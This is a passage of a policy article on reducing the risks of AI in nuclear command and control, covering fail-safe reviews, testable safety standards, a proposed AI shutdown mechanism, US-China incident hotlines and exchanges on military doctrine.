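In a fail-safe review, a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways they could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, describes such reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic. In the ten-minute case, reviewers could feed false data into the warning programs, measure how long the independent check takes, and find out which displays depend on the same model.

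The United States conducted a review in 2022, and Su and colleagues want future reviews to examine failures of AI models. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, AI undermines several assumptions behind earlier safety work, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. A review may therefore become outdated when a supplier updates a model. The European Leadership Network commentary recommends that states repeat reviews as the technology changes and check that people can still interrupt automated processes. In 2025, Britain said only that it was researching the risks of AI in sensitive applications.

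Reviews have wide support among researchers. They avoid the biggest objection to a treaty because no rival has to enter a command centre, but this also means that rivals cannot judge how thorough the reviews are. A state could publish a review's date and scope and say whether it had fixed the faults. That would show that the review took place, but not whether it was done well.

Reviewers also need standards to test against. After its April 2025 workshop in Washington, the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that no credible framework exists for certifying and verifying AI in military systems, "much less for NC3". Its *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) announced four working groups, including one on norms and governance, and called for wargames that test decision-support tools under pressure.

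General Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that research must map the cascading risks of AI in nuclear command, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. Su and colleagues suggest that national regulators follow the EU's AI Act, which places stricter duties on suppliers of riskier systems. They also propose a shutdown mechanism for nuclear uses. This would make an alert safer only if officers could carry on without the AI, because otherwise switching it off would leave them with no picture of the attack.

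The main dispute is over what a standard should measure. In War on the Rocks, Saltini and Pan proposed a limit on the risk of an accidental launch. Officials could use it to compare a new program with the one it replaced, but they might come to trust a figure based on guesses. Limits on parts of the system, such as a maximum time for an independent check, would be less ambitious but testable. Rivals could agree on such limits without sharing their results, though each would have to trust the other to apply them.

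### Hotlines and exchanges on doctrine

A hotline could help the leader during the ten minutes. Moscow and Washington have had one since 1963, and in 2013 they agreed to add a link for cyber incidents. Jiang proposed a US-China military hotline for AI incidents, so that either government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A hotline is the easiest instrument to verify, because either side can make a test call. It is harder to know whether anyone would answer in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese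 balloon crossed the United States. She says officials in Beijing wait for the top leaders to agree on a response, which can take days.

Even if the rival answers the call, the leader cannot know whether a denial is true, since a real attacker would also deny attacking. The call is most useful if the rival offers something to check. For example, if the rival says the bright spots are a fire at a fuel depot, the warning officers can compare the depot's location with that of the spots.

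Exchanges on doctrine could build some of that understanding before a crisis. The European Leadership Network commentary uses the Vienna Document as a model. Under that agreement, European and other states share military information and announce major exercises in advance. An equivalent for AI could begin with voluntary exchanges on national principles for human control and advance notice of exercises involving autonomous systems. Su and colleagues draw on US-Soviet agreements of 1972 and 1989 that set rules for dangerous encounters between the two countries' forces. States can verify compliance with such rules more easily than with rules about software, because ship and aircraft crews can see whether the other side's drones keep their distance.

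Such exchanges would not require either side to slow its development of AI, but political suspicion still limits them. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open its AI to China. Beijing regards many American technology controls as attempts to preserve US dominance. The two governments still scheduled a dialogue on AI for November.

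Researchers are still working out which combination of these measures would be practical. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* calls existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot" and describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The partners plan to draw up a list of specific policy options, test them for the United States through table-top exercises and other feedback, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there. Starting with the United States makes sense because more is publicly known about its system. But a rule written for a president who can order a launch alone may need considerable changes for a state such as India, where a political council authorises nuclear use.
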